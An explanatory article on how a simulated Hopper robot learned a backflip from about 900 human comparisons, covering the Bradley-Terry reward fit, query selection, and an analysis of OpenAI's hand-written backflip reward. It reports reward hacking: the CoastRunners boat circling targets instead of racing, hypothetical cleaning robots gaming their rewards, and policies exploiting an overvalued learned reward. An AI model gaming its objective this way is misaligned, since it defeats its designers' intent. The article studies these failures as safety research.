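# The 2017 simulated backflip: 900 human comparisons against a hand-written reward

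## Reward functions and the trouble with writing them

In June 2017 the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without giving it a formula for a backflip. A person watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that came closer to a flip. About 900 of these choices were enough, and they took less than an hour. OpenAI's researchers had spent two hours writing a formula to score the robot's movements. A robot trained on that formula also flipped, but they described the result as "a lot less elegant" in a footnote to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). They concluded that in many cases people could convey a specific goal faster and more intuitively by giving feedback than by writing the goal out by hand.

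### Trial and error in a simulator

Both robots learned by reinforcement learning, which *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, explains as learning "by trial and error". At each time step, the robot's controller receives an observation, a list of numbers describing the state of the body, and sends back an action. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. Here it is a neural network whose weights start out random, so the robot flails at first.

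What improves them, in the ordinary version of the method, is a reward function: a rule that gives a number for each moment of behaviour. The computer runs the policy, adds up the reward, and shifts the weights so that actions which led to more reward than usual become more likely. Then it does the same again, many thousands of times. The total that training pushes upwards is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

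where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant reward count for less. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper behind both announcements, set γ to 0.995 for their robots, which means that a reward 200 steps away counts for a little over a third of the same reward now.

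Learning this way involves many falls, which do no damage because the robot exists only in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that computes how jointed bodies move under gravity, contact and motor forces. MuJoCo also runs much faster than real time. In OpenAI's backflip experiment, the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience while the person giving feedback worked for less than an hour.

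The robot is the Hopper, a standard test body for this kind of research. It moves only in a vertical plane and has a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, connected in that order by three hinged joints. Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the reference page in a widely used software library, documents its actions and observations. An action is three numbers between −1 and 1, one turning force (torque) per joint. An observation is eleven numbers. Five give the torso's height and tilt and the angles of the three joints. The other six give the torso's horizontal and vertical speed, how fast it is rotating, and how fast each joint is turning.

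The Hopper's usual task is to hop to the right. Its usual reward at each step is one point for staying upright and in bounds, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. This formula is easy to write because the simulator already tracks forward movement as a single quantity. No such quantity exists for a backflip, which is a sequence in which the robot pushes off, turns once backwards in the air, and lands on its foot. A reward function of this kind, whether written by a person or learned by a program, scores one moment at a time, so it has to reward separate moments of a movement that people recognise as a whole.

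The stock rules also end an attempt once the torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, which would stop a flip near its start. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings like this from their robot tasks, because ending an attempt whenever the robot falls reveals something about what the designers want, even if the reward is hidden.

### The boat that did not finish the race

If the formula differs from what the designer wants, training optimizes for the formula. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Dario Amodei, who also worked on the backflip, and Jack Clark, describes a well-known case in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game.

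CoastRunners gives players points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect this aim, and they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games with the score as the reward. The trained boat did not need to complete the course. It turned in a large circle in an isolated lagoon and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timed so that it arrived just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and travelled the wrong way down the track. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by finishing the course normally.

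The learning algorithm had worked correctly. DeepMind (2020) later treated the points for targets as a case of reward shaping, which means adding reward for intermediate progress so that a behaviour is easier to learn. A boat that steers at random may never cross a finish line, and if reward came only at the line, it would have nothing to learn from. Points along the route solve that problem, but they can also change which behaviour gets the most reward, and here they made circling score better than racing. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if the bonus at each step equals the change in some fixed measure of progress, because a boat that circles back then loses on the return what it gained on the way out. The CoastRunners targets did not meet this condition, because they gave points again every time they reappeared.

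The boat example is weaker evidence about goals that people cannot write down than its fame suggests. OpenAI used a score that the game's makers had designed for another purpose. Nobody there had tried and failed to write a reward for finishing a boat race, and "cross the line first" is not hard to state. The example does show that a plausible stand-in for a goal can be badly wrong, and that competent people may not notice until they see the trained behaviour.

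Six months earlier, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had already described the general problem. They sorted the ways a machine learning system might cause accidents, and one group began with the wrong objective. Their running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may close its eyes, and if it is rewarded for each mess it cleans, it may make more. They call this reward hacking, in which an easy solution maximises the formula but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". They also describe a less obvious failure, in which the robot does the job but knocks over a vase on the way, because a formula that covers only the job in effect gives no weight to anything else.

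OpenAI's ungainly backflip is more like the example of a robot knocking over a vase its reward function ignores than the example of a robot closing its eyes to avoid seeing a mess. The backflipping robot did flip, but its reward formula left out something about how the flip should look.

Amodei and colleagues argued that these failures have general causes and can't all be blamed on careless designers. Sensors capture only part of what the designer cares about. More complicated systems have more loopholes. And a measure that correlates with success in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises it hard. For instance, the amount of bleach a cleaning robot uses might track how much it cleans, until the robot is rewarded for using bleach and pours it down the drain.

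Christiano and colleagues cite this paper for the concern that the objectives of learning systems may not match human values, and two of them, Paul Christiano and Amodei, co-wrote it. The 2017 paper's own examples are everyday tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A reward for either would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to build one.

### Writing, demonstrating, judging

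Writing a reward function is one of several ways to tell a machine what you want. *Interactive Robot Education* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag) lists three: a person can define a reward function, supply examples of the behaviour to imitate, or compare two attempts that the learner proposes. It describes comparison as the least demanding, because the person provides only a few bits of information. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) ranks four options from most to least expertise required: assigning a reward to every state, demonstrating a solution, correcting the machine's attempt, and saying which of two attempts is better.

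A demonstration can be used to train a policy in two ways. In imitation learning, the policy copies the demonstrated actions. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behaviour, then trains a policy on it. Either would probably have corrected the boat's behaviour, and OpenAI listed demonstrations first among its possible remedies. Nearly everyone who plays CoastRunners tries to complete the course, using the same controls as the program, so an imitator would try to complete it too.

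Demonstrating a flip is much harder with the Hopper, which has one leg and no arms. To demonstrate one directly, a person would have to supply three torques at every time step, fast enough to keep the Hopper balanced, and practice with their own body would help little. A recording of a gymnast would not transfer in any simple way either, because the gymnast jumps from two legs and swings two arms.

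Christiano and colleagues say that demonstration is difficult for robots "with many degrees of freedom but very non-human morphology". The Hopper fits the second half of that description better than the first, since six numbers describe its posture and position and it has only three motors. Its strange body and the speed of the control make demonstration hard but not impossible.

Judging is different because it does not depend on the judge's body. Most people who could not write a formula for a backflip, or steer a Hopper through one, can still tell a good attempt from a bad one. The 2017 paper therefore focuses on tasks where people can "only *recognize* the desired behavior". But each judgment carries very little information. Nine hundred either-or answers come to about 113 bytes, less than one text message can hold.

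Christiano and colleagues point out that scoring every moment of training would also take too much of a person's time, because some systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead fit a second neural network to the human choices and used its output as the reward. This reduces the difficulty but also shifts it to the learned reward, which is still a kind of formula, though nobody wrote it. Amodei and colleagues had warned a year earlier that such a function may be open to hacking if it gives absurdly high values somewhere.

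### Learning from comparisons before 2017

The idea of training a controller on comparisons was several years old by then. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli started from the same observation, that an expert who cannot easily demonstrate a behaviour may still recognise it. Their program showed an expert pairs of short runs that began from the same state, and the expert chose the one closer to the target. They assumed that the expert had an ideal policy in mind and preferred the run closer to what that policy would have done, and the program estimated that policy from the choices. They tested this on four standard problems, including balancing a bicycle and swinging a two-link robot. In these tests an automated expert, rather than a person, made the choices by comparing each run with a target policy that the researchers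 had designed by hand.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) developed *APRIL* with robot swarms in mind. The designer of a swarm knows what it should do as a whole, but can neither demonstrate the behaviour nor work out what reward it implies for one robot. In *APRIL*, the robot makes an attempt, the expert says whether it beats the best attempt so far, and the program updates its estimate of what the expert values before choosing the next attempt.

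The method was tested on two small simulated problems. In one, an underpowered car has to get up a hill. In the other, a program sets a cancer patient's drug dose over twelve months, where a higher dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity. The method needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert demonstration and took two rounds on the cancer problem and about seven on the car. Learning from a demonstration was therefore quicker when a good one was available. The rankings again came from a program, which in the cancer problem preferred whichever treatment ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity.

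That rule is itself a written goal, as was the automated expert's target policy in the work of Wilson and colleagues. Using written goals was a sensible way to make the experiments repeatable, but it meant that neither paper tested whether comparisons could recover a goal that nobody had managed to program. Akrour and colleagues went somewhat further in 2014. They allowed for a user who makes mistakes when two attempts are close in value, reported success on benchmark problems after a handful of interactions, and used the same method to program a Nao, a small humanoid robot.

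Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as the two papers by Akrour's group, and that their way of collecting comparisons closely follows Wilson's. They claim that the scale is new. By their account, the earlier continuous problems had four degrees of freedom and used a reward that was a simple weighted sum of hand-coded features, whereas their own physics tasks had dozens of degrees of freedom and needed a neural network for the reward. This is not quite fair to *APRIL*, which did use a weighted sum but took its features from a program that automatically clustered the sensor and motor readings. The Hopper, which performed the backflip, also has only six degrees of freedom. The backflip was harder than the earlier tasks mainly because it required a jump with a full turn and a landing.

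The 2017 team also asked people to compare clips of a second or two, whereas the Paris group had asked for rankings of whole attempts. The shorter clips let the team collect roughly a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human effort.

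## How 900 comparisons taught the robot to backflip

The backflip needed a second kind of neural network besides the policy, the learned reward, which Christiano and colleagues call the reward predictor. It took an observation and an action and returned a number, an estimate of how much that moment added to what the person wanted to see. The person's comparisons of clips shaped the learned reward, the learned reward trained the policy, and the policy's attempts supplied new clips to compare.

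### Three processes at once

The program ran three processes asynchronously. In the first, the policy moved the Hopper in the simulator, the learned reward scored every moment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the total score. The second took short clips from the recorded behaviour and sent them to a person in pairs. The third refitted the learned reward to all the person's comparisons so far and passed the new version to the first. The robot could therefore keep practising while the person looked at clips, and the reward it practised on kept changing.

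Many learning algorithms have trouble with a reward that changes during training, so the team chose trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which improves the policy in small steps by limiting how much each update can change it. They kept settings that already worked on ordinary robot tasks and adjusted only the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for varied actions. Without enough variety, a policy can start repeating the same movements early and stop trying others that a later version of the reward would favour.

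If the team had kept the early endings, the policy could have learned part of the goal from them without any comparisons. The stock Hopper's attempt ends when it tips over or its torso sinks below 0.7 metres. If the learned reward happened to average a little above zero, longer attempts would earn more, so the policy would learn to stay upright. In the standard tasks, Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, and the program had to learn this penalty from comparisons. They also dropped the usual penalty for large torques, because a person watching a video can't see torques.

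### From answers to a reward

The person saw two clips side by side and could pick the left as better, pick the right, call it a tie, or say they couldn't tell. If the person picked a clip or called a tie, the program stored both clips with a pair of weights that add up to 1. It stored (1, 0) for the left clip, (0, 1) for the right, and (½, ½) for a tie. It discarded pairs the person couldn't judge.

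For the standard tasks, the authors instructed contractors in writing to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they could see in it. The authors judged the backflip clips themselves.

The program then needed a way to get from choices to numbers. Call the two clips 1 and 2, and let R₁ and R₂ be the learned reward added up over all the moments in each. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

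P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives an estimate of who will win. Here the "players" are clips and the "rating" is the total reward. Dividing through by exp(R₁) shows that only the gap matters:

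P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

If the learned reward adds up to 2.0 for the left clip and 0.5 for the right one, the exponentials of these totals are 7.39 and 1.65. The predicted chance that the person picks the left clip is then 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or 0.82.

The 2017 program made one change to this formula, adding an assumed 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, with either clip equally likely. The prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.79.

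To fit the learned reward, the program adjusts the network's weights to make a quantity called the cross-entropy loss as small as possible. With μ₁ and μ₂ standing for the two stored weights, the loss for one comparison is

loss = −μ₁ ln P(1 over 2) − μ₂ ln P(2 over 1)

and the total is the sum over all stored comparisons. The loss is small when the person gives the answer that the formula made likely. For the two clips in the example, with the allowance for random answers included, it comes out as follows.

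| Answer | Stored weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Left is better | (1, 0) | 0.24 |
| Right is better | (0, 1) | 1.54 |
| Tie | (½, ½) | 0.89 |
| Can't tell | not stored | none |

If the person picks the left clip, the prediction was already roughly correct, and fitting widens the gap between the two totals only slightly. If the person picks the right clip, fitting shifts the totals in the opposite direction, nearly four times as strongly. After a tie, fitting brings the totals closer together, because the loss for a tie is lowest (0.69) when they are equal.

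The allowance for random answers matters most when the gap between the two totals is large. If they differed by 10 and the person pressed the wrong key, the plain formula would give a loss of about 10, and that slip could distort the whole fit. With the allowance, no single answer can add more than 3.0 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues justify the change by saying that people make mistakes at a steady rate, even when one clip is obviously better.

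The human comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, because the predictions depend only on the difference between two clips' total rewards. Adding the same amount to the reward at every moment changes no prediction if the clips are the same length. The program therefore shifted and rescaled the learned reward to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 before TRPO used it.

Each answer compares whole clips, but the learned reward has to score single moments, so the formula adds up the scores of the moments in each clip. When the person prefers a clip, the fit raises the score of every moment in it, including the dull ones. Moments that keep appearing in preferred clips end up with high scores, and moments that appear equally often in preferred and rejected clips end up near the middle. The sum counts every moment equally, so it doesn't matter whether the good part comes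 first or last.

The network scores each moment separately and has no memory of earlier ones, so it can't count turns. This didn't matter for a single backflip. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes a harder version in which the Hopper had to turn more than once in each jump. The robot learned a double backflip from 300 human answers when its reward could take earlier moments into account, but failed to learn it with a moment-by-moment reward.

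The reward network had two hidden layers of 64 units each. If its inputs were the stock Hopper's eleven observation numbers and three torques, it had 5,185 adjustable weights, or nearly six for every answer the person gave. A network with that many weights can memorise the answers without learning anything that carries over to new clips. To guard against this, the program held back about 37 percent (1/e) of the answers and tested the network's predictions on them. It also penalised large weights, and tuned the penalty so that the loss on the held-back answers stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the answers used for fitting.

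### Which clips the person saw

The clips lasted 1.5 seconds. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while just to understand very short clips, while for longer clips the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to the length. They aimed for the shortest clip at which this proportional growth held. They add in the conference version that cutting clips below one or two seconds saved people little time in early experiments.

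The two clips in a pair almost never started from the same position. One might show the robot pushing off and the other landing, and it isn't obvious how to choose between a strong take-off and a clean landing. Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem in 2012 by starting both simulator runs from the same state. The 2017 team did not do this because, in more complicated tasks, a randomly chosen state may be one the robot could never reach. They found that the method worked despite the ambiguity, even with contractors who did not know how it operated.

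About 225 of the 900 backflip comparisons, a quarter of the total, came from a policy that had not yet learned anything. RL-Teacher, code that OpenAI released later, shows how such a start works in an example with a simulated arm. The program records 875 clips of random movement, then pauses until a person has compared 175 pairs. It fits the learned reward to those answers before training begins, and then presents a new comparison every few seconds.

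The first clips of the Hopper would not have shown anything like a flip, but a person could still prefer some to others, for instance a robot toppling backwards over one toppling forwards. The first learned reward probably captured a preference like this. A policy trained on it would topple backwards more often and perhaps faster, which would give the person better clips to compare next.

After this opening batch the rate of questions fell as training went on. In the robot tasks, after T time steps the rate was proportional to

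2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

so it had halved after 2 million steps and was down to a tenth after 18 million. The schedule was a compromise. The learned reward has to be reasonably good from the start, or the policy wastes its practice, but it also has to keep up as the policy reaches positions that no earlier clip showed. Leike and colleagues report what happened in tests where the feedback stopped too early. The network had to estimate rewards for situations nobody had judged, it sometimes put them far too high, and the policy then learned strange behaviour to collect them. People don't answer at a perfectly regular pace, so with human judges the team could follow the schedule only approximately.

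The program also used predictions of the person's answers to choose which pairs to send. It kept three reward networks, known as an ensemble. Each network learned from its own random sample of the stored answers, drawn with replacement, so that some answers appeared twice and others not at all. The program rescaled the networks' outputs separately and used the average as the reward for training. To choose questions, it drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had all three networks predict the person's choice for each, and sent the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

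OpenAI described these as the pairs where the system is "most uncertain about which is better". That is slightly imprecise, because the program looks for disagreement among its three networks. If all three give the first clip a 50 percent chance of being better, they agree, and the program passes the pair over. The pair may show two equally bad attempts. A pair that gets 90 percent from one network and 10 percent from another is more useful, because at least one network has learned something wrong and the human's answer will help correct it.

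It is doubtful how much this selection helped the backflip. Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation, and in their tests it made some tasks worse. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) still describes disagreement within an ensemble as the most common way of choosing questions by uncertainty. But *PB²* (2025) found that reward ensembles of this kind quickly lose their diversity, and three networks that agree can't identify useful questions. *LEMUR* (2026) compared random pairs with the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large, the same ratio as in 2017, though it measured uncertainty differently. Choosing uncertain pairs brought a modest gain, and the amount of behaviour that each question covered mattered considerably more. Neither experiment repeated the backflip, but they suggest that a similar number of randomly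 chosen pairs might have been enough.

### The result and its figures

After 900 comparisons the Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and go straight into the next one. Christiano and colleagues write that it did this consistently. They used the same settings as in their standard robot tasks, without tuning the method for the flip.

The evidence for the backflip is a video and four still frames. In the standard tasks, the team could check the trained robot against the hidden reward function, but the backflip had no such function, and they say they can only judge such behaviours by watching them. They don't report a success rate or the number of training runs. The released code comes with a gallery of tricks that includes a Hopper backflip, and according to the *rl-teacher* documentation, "all videos are cherry-picked". The method can clearly produce a good backflip, but how reliably it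 does so is unknown.

The reported human time is plausible. Giving 900 answers in under an hour leaves less than 4 seconds for each, including the time to watch two 1.5-second clips side by side. Contractors on the standard tasks averaged 3 to 5 seconds per answer, so the authors worked at a brisk but ordinary pace.

How much of the robot's practice the person saw is uncertain. Nine hundred pairs are 1,800 clips, which at 1.5 seconds each make 45 minutes of footage, or about 1 percent of the 70 hours of simulated practice. This roughly fits the paper's abstract, which gives less than 1 percent for the method in general. Leike and colleagues put the share at "around 0.1%", about a tenth of the calculated share.

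Part of the gap may come from the difference between video time and simulated time. In the paper, a 1.5-second clip covered between 15 and 60 time steps, depending on the task. One step of the stock Hopper lasts 0.008 seconds, according to Gymnasium, so even 60 steps would take just under half a second in the simulator. If the backflip used the stock step, the person watched the clips at about a third of real speed or less, and saw at most about 0.3 percent of the practice. That is still some way from 0.1 percent. The paper's main Atari experiments don't match that figure either, since 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips are about 0.55 percent of 50 million steps of play. The DeepMind figure is probably a rough order of magnitude for the method as a whole, and 1 percent is probably the safer number for the backflip.

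### What "900 bits" means

OpenAI wrote that the algorithm "needed 900 bits of feedback" to learn the backflip. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. If one answer is more likely than the other, the reply is less of a surprise and carries less. For a question whose likelier answer has probability p, the average information is

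H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 when p is 0.5. In the worked example, where the program gave the left clip a 79 percent chance, the answer would carry about 0.75 bits. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) makes the same general point that each comparison gives at most 1 bit, and that the yield should fall as the program learns to predict more of the answers.

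A two-way answer carries at most one bit, so 900 answers carry at most 900 bits. Mistakes lower that limit. If one answer in ten is random, one in twenty is wrong, and a two-way answer with that error rate carries at most 0.71 bits about what the person wants. The limit for 900 answers is then about 640 bits. The tie button raises the limit, because a third possible answer allows a little more than one bit per comparison, but the 900-bit figure ignores this.

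Either number is far too small to describe how to do a backflip. The game of twenty questions shows how the robot could learn one anyway. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one object among about a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), but only if the player asking the questions already knows what the million objects are, because the answers only select among them.

In the backflip experiment, the simulator supplied most of the other information needed to learn the movement. The person only had to indicate which results were closer to a flip. The comparisons didn't specify how hard the Hopper should push with its foot, or when it should bend its knee to land upright. The policy learned this by trial and error over 70 hours of practice, or between 2.5 million and 31.5 million time steps, depending on the length of a step. At each step, it received the consequences of an action under gravity and contact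 with the ground, along with a score from the learned reward.

Before collecting the first comparison, the researchers had also chosen TRPO and settings that suited robots of this type. The Hopper's observations list the torso's height and rotation speed as separate numbers, and OpenAI's hand-written reward also uses both. Training the learned reward therefore did not involve learning to find the robot's position or direction of rotation in images. The Atari rewards did have to be learned from images, and the main experiments used 5,500 human comparisons per game, about six times as many as the backflip. One would expect learning from images to take more comparisons, but the games differ from the backflip in too many other ways for that ratio to measure the value of good observations.

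Scoring all the practice directly would have taken a person 70 hours, while answering 900 comparisons took one. Christiano and colleagues estimated that in an Atari run with 5,000 answers, about five hours of human work would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. At that wage, the judging for the backflip cost about $7. They concluded that reducing the number of questions further would have diminishing returns, since computing already cost about as much as the human work. That calculation depends on practice being cheap, as it is in a simulator.

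## The reward function written by hand

OpenAI printed its hand-written backflip reward in the footnote, as a six-line Python function. With plain names in place of the program's variables, the robot's reward at each moment is

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor power + 0.05 × backward speed)

The function reads its inputs from the Hopper's observation by index. The indices match the table in Gymnasium's documentation, which counts from 0.

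| Term | Name in the code | How the function computes it | Effect on the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward spin | backroll | minus entry 7, the torso's turning speed | multiplies it |
| Height | height | entry 0, the height of the torso | +0.375 at the starting height of 1.25 m |
| Motor power | vel_act | each motor's torque times the turning speed of its joint (entries 8, 9 and 10), added up | between −3 and +3 |
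| Backward speed | backslide | minus entry 5, the torso's horizontal speed | between −0.5 and +0.5 |

Torque times turning speed is mechanical power. It is positive when a motor pushes its joint in the direction it is already turning, and negative when the motor acts as a brake. The simulator limits torques to between −1 and 1 and cuts off all observed speeds at 10 in either direction, which gives the ranges in the table.

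Suppose the torso spins backwards at 5 radians per second (about 0.8 turns per second) at a height of 1.2 metres, with a motor power of 2 and a backward speed of 1 metre per second. The terms in the bracket add up to 1 + 0.36 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 1.61, so the reward is 5 × 1.61 = 8.05. Spin contributes 5 points, height 1.8, motor power 1 and backward speed 0.25. A robot that isn't spinning earns 0, whatever its posture.

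### What the formula rewards

Several consequences follow from the arithmetic alone, whatever OpenAI's robot actually did.

Multiplying by the spin was a good choice because the robot gets no reward for height or motor power unless its torso is turning. If the formula had added them as separate terms, the robot could have collected reward by standing tall or shaking its joints.

Summed over time, the reward mostly measures how far the torso has turned backward, because the spin at each step times the default step length of 0.008 seconds is the angle turned during that step. Ignoring discounting, one full backward turn earns 2π / 0.008, or about 785 points, before the height, power and speed terms are included. It doesn't matter whether the turn is fast or slow, provided the spin stays below the cut-off of 10. Rocking back and forth earns almost nothing, because the robot loses the points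 it gained from tipping back when it tips forward again. Because of the height term, the two don't cancel exactly if the robot is higher when it tips back. Tipping back by one radian at 1.2 metres and forward again at 0.8 metres earns about 15 points, far less than the roughly 1,070 for a full turn at 1.2 metres.

The formula has no term for landing upright, for pausing between flips, or for posture. It doesn't use the torso's tilt, even though that is entry 1 of the observation. A robot that turns over twice and collapses therefore gets about twice as much reward as one that does a single clean flip and stands still, though most people would choose the clean flip as the better backflip. Landing well can still help indirectly, because a fallen robot has to get up before it can jump into another turn. Pausing only reduces the total reward, since each attempt has a fixed length.

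Height gives the Hopper only a weak reason to leave the ground. At the same spin and with the other two terms at zero, the reward is 21 percent higher with the torso at 1.2 metres than at 0.4 metres. The Hopper would earn more by rolling along the floor if it could spin a quarter faster that way than by somersaulting.

Unlike the stock reward, which penalises torque, the power term adds reward when the motors drive the joints hard. If the torso is still turning backwards when the motors brake, as they do when a leg bends to absorb a landing, the term subtracts reward. This would favour forceful movements over smooth ones.

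The formula also rewards forward spin if the motors brake hard enough to make the bracket negative, because forward spin counts as negative and two negatives multiply to a positive. At a height of 1.2 metres with no horizontal movement, the bracket becomes negative once the motor power falls below −13.6. With a power of −20 the bracket is −0.64, and a forward spin of 5 radians per second earns 3.2 points. OpenAI does not report that any robot exploited this loophole. It would be hard to exploit for long, because the joints would have to keep turning fast against their own motors.

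### Running it on the Hopper

OpenAI told readers that they could replicate the flip by using this function in Gym, the software library that included the Hopper. The function isn't enough by itself, because the stock rule ends an attempt once the torso tilts too far. Leaning back from upright to that limit earns about 34 points at the starting height. A robot trained under this rule could learn to lean backwards, but it could never flip. OpenAI's robot did flip, so the rule can't have been in force, although the footnote doesn't mention it.

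Anyone repeating the experiment today can switch the rule off with one setting, and each attempt then runs for its full 1,000 steps, or 8 seconds. According to Gymnasium, version 2 of the Hopper and earlier versions had no such settings. A reader in 2017 would almost certainly have had one of those versions, and would have needed to edit the simulator's code or write a wrapper around it. The new function also has to replace the stock reward completely, because the stock reward includes forward speed, while the backflip formula favours moving backwards.

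### Two hours of work

OpenAI spent two hours writing a reward function by hand. The simulated robot trained with it can do a backflip, but less elegantly than the one trained on human comparisons. The only evidence for the difference is two short animations shown side by side.

In the announcement, Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray write that "we" took two hours. They don't say which of them wrote the function, how many drafts they tried, or whether the two hours include waiting for robots to train. They also don't specify the learning algorithm, its settings, or how many robots they trained on the final version. The weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 are round numbers, which could be first guesses or the result of several rounds of tuning.

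The waiting time could make a large difference. In Stanford's *CS 234* (2025), a course assignment in which students train the Hopper to hop, a single training run can take up to 90 minutes. At that speed, two hours would have allowed only one test. OpenAI may well have had faster machines, which could have allowed many drafts in the same two hours.

The function also fits poorly with the research paper, in which Christiano and colleagues write that it is "unclear how to hand-engineer a reward function" for new behaviours such as the backflip. The function in the footnote did produce a backflip, though an ungainly one. It remained unclear how to write a function for a flip that people would find good.

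### How experts write rewards

One function, written once, is weak evidence of how hard it is to write rewards in general. Studies of people who write them for a living or for research are better evidence.

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train a program that moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The program should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, as well as the learning algorithm and its settings.

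A reward of 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have encoded the goal exactly, and all the algorithms available to the participants could learn from it. Yet 97 percent of the participants added reward for something else, and 53 percent submitted a function that failed to encode the task. Many of the faulty functions worked when the food and water were close together and failed only when they were in opposite corners. Participants tried 4.1 functions on average.

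The most common mistake was to rate each situation by how good it seemed, without considering how the ratings would add up over time. The researchers heard 83 percent of participants reason this way, while only 30 percent mentioned accumulation. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. Under these ratings, which look reasonable as a ranking, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 points a step, because going for food risks becoming thirsty on the way. OpenAI's backflip formula avoids this mistake because it gives nothing for being in a good position, and its main term adds up to the angle turned.

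The same work also found that how well a reward function performs can depend on the training settings, which bears more directly on the clumsy flip. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions for the grid world under different settings and ranked them by how well the trained programs did at the real task. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One function led to scores at least four times as high with the lower discount factor. The functions people chose also depended on their settings. Of 22 participants who had tried more than one function and whose functions worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had earlier written one that did much better than their final choice under at least one standard algorithm.

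One training run with unknown settings isn't enough to judge a reward function. The flip from OpenAI's hand-written reward may have been inelegant partly because of how the robot was trained, and the footnote doesn't give enough detail to check.

The grid-world study is limited because most of its "experts" were students and they had only an hour, although their task was far simpler than a backflip. It also needed a task with a known correct score, which a backflip lacks. Still, it makes the two hours OpenAI spent on its reward function look unremarkable, and it suggests that producing the intended movement at all was a fairly good result.

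Reward functions in published research have similar problems. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars, and examined 10 of them closely, usually with help from their authors. For nine of these, they could calculate the total reward in two imaginary cases. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher total. The other two ranked staying parked above a drive that was certain to crash, but they still rewarded driving more than staying parked even if the car crashed far more often than drunk teenage drivers do.

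Not all of these functions were meant for real roads, and one came from a racing video game. Researchers may also keep crash penalties low on purpose, because a car penalized heavily for crashing may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start with a low penalty and raise it as the driving improves.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" found that 13 of the 19 publications it reviewed rewarded ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, and not just results such as arriving safely. It recommends measuring outcomes and keeping any hints about method separate. The backflip formula mixes the two. Turning backwards is part of the goal, while motor power and backward speed look like hints about how to get the robot over. The formula also fails the test for missing attributes in the paper's checklist for reward functions, because it ignores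 the landing.

All eight teams that described how they had designed their rewards said they used trial and error. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 percent of 24 practitioners said the same about their most recent reward function. Trial and error can catch obvious failures, such as a car driving in circles, because somebody sees them and changes the formula. But the resulting reward may suit only the algorithm and training time used in the tests. Readers usually can't tell whether it does, because only one of the ten publications fully described its reward, discount factor, rules for ending an attempt and length of time step. Of these four, OpenAI's footnote gives only the reward.

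Part of the difficulty is that people find it hard to predict behaviour from a formula. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) showed 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for the same grid world, along with a ranking of 12 recorded attempts, with video clips, and asked which function better matched the ranking. Participants who saw only the two functions and the ranking picked the function that trained better programs 65 percent of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. One said it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

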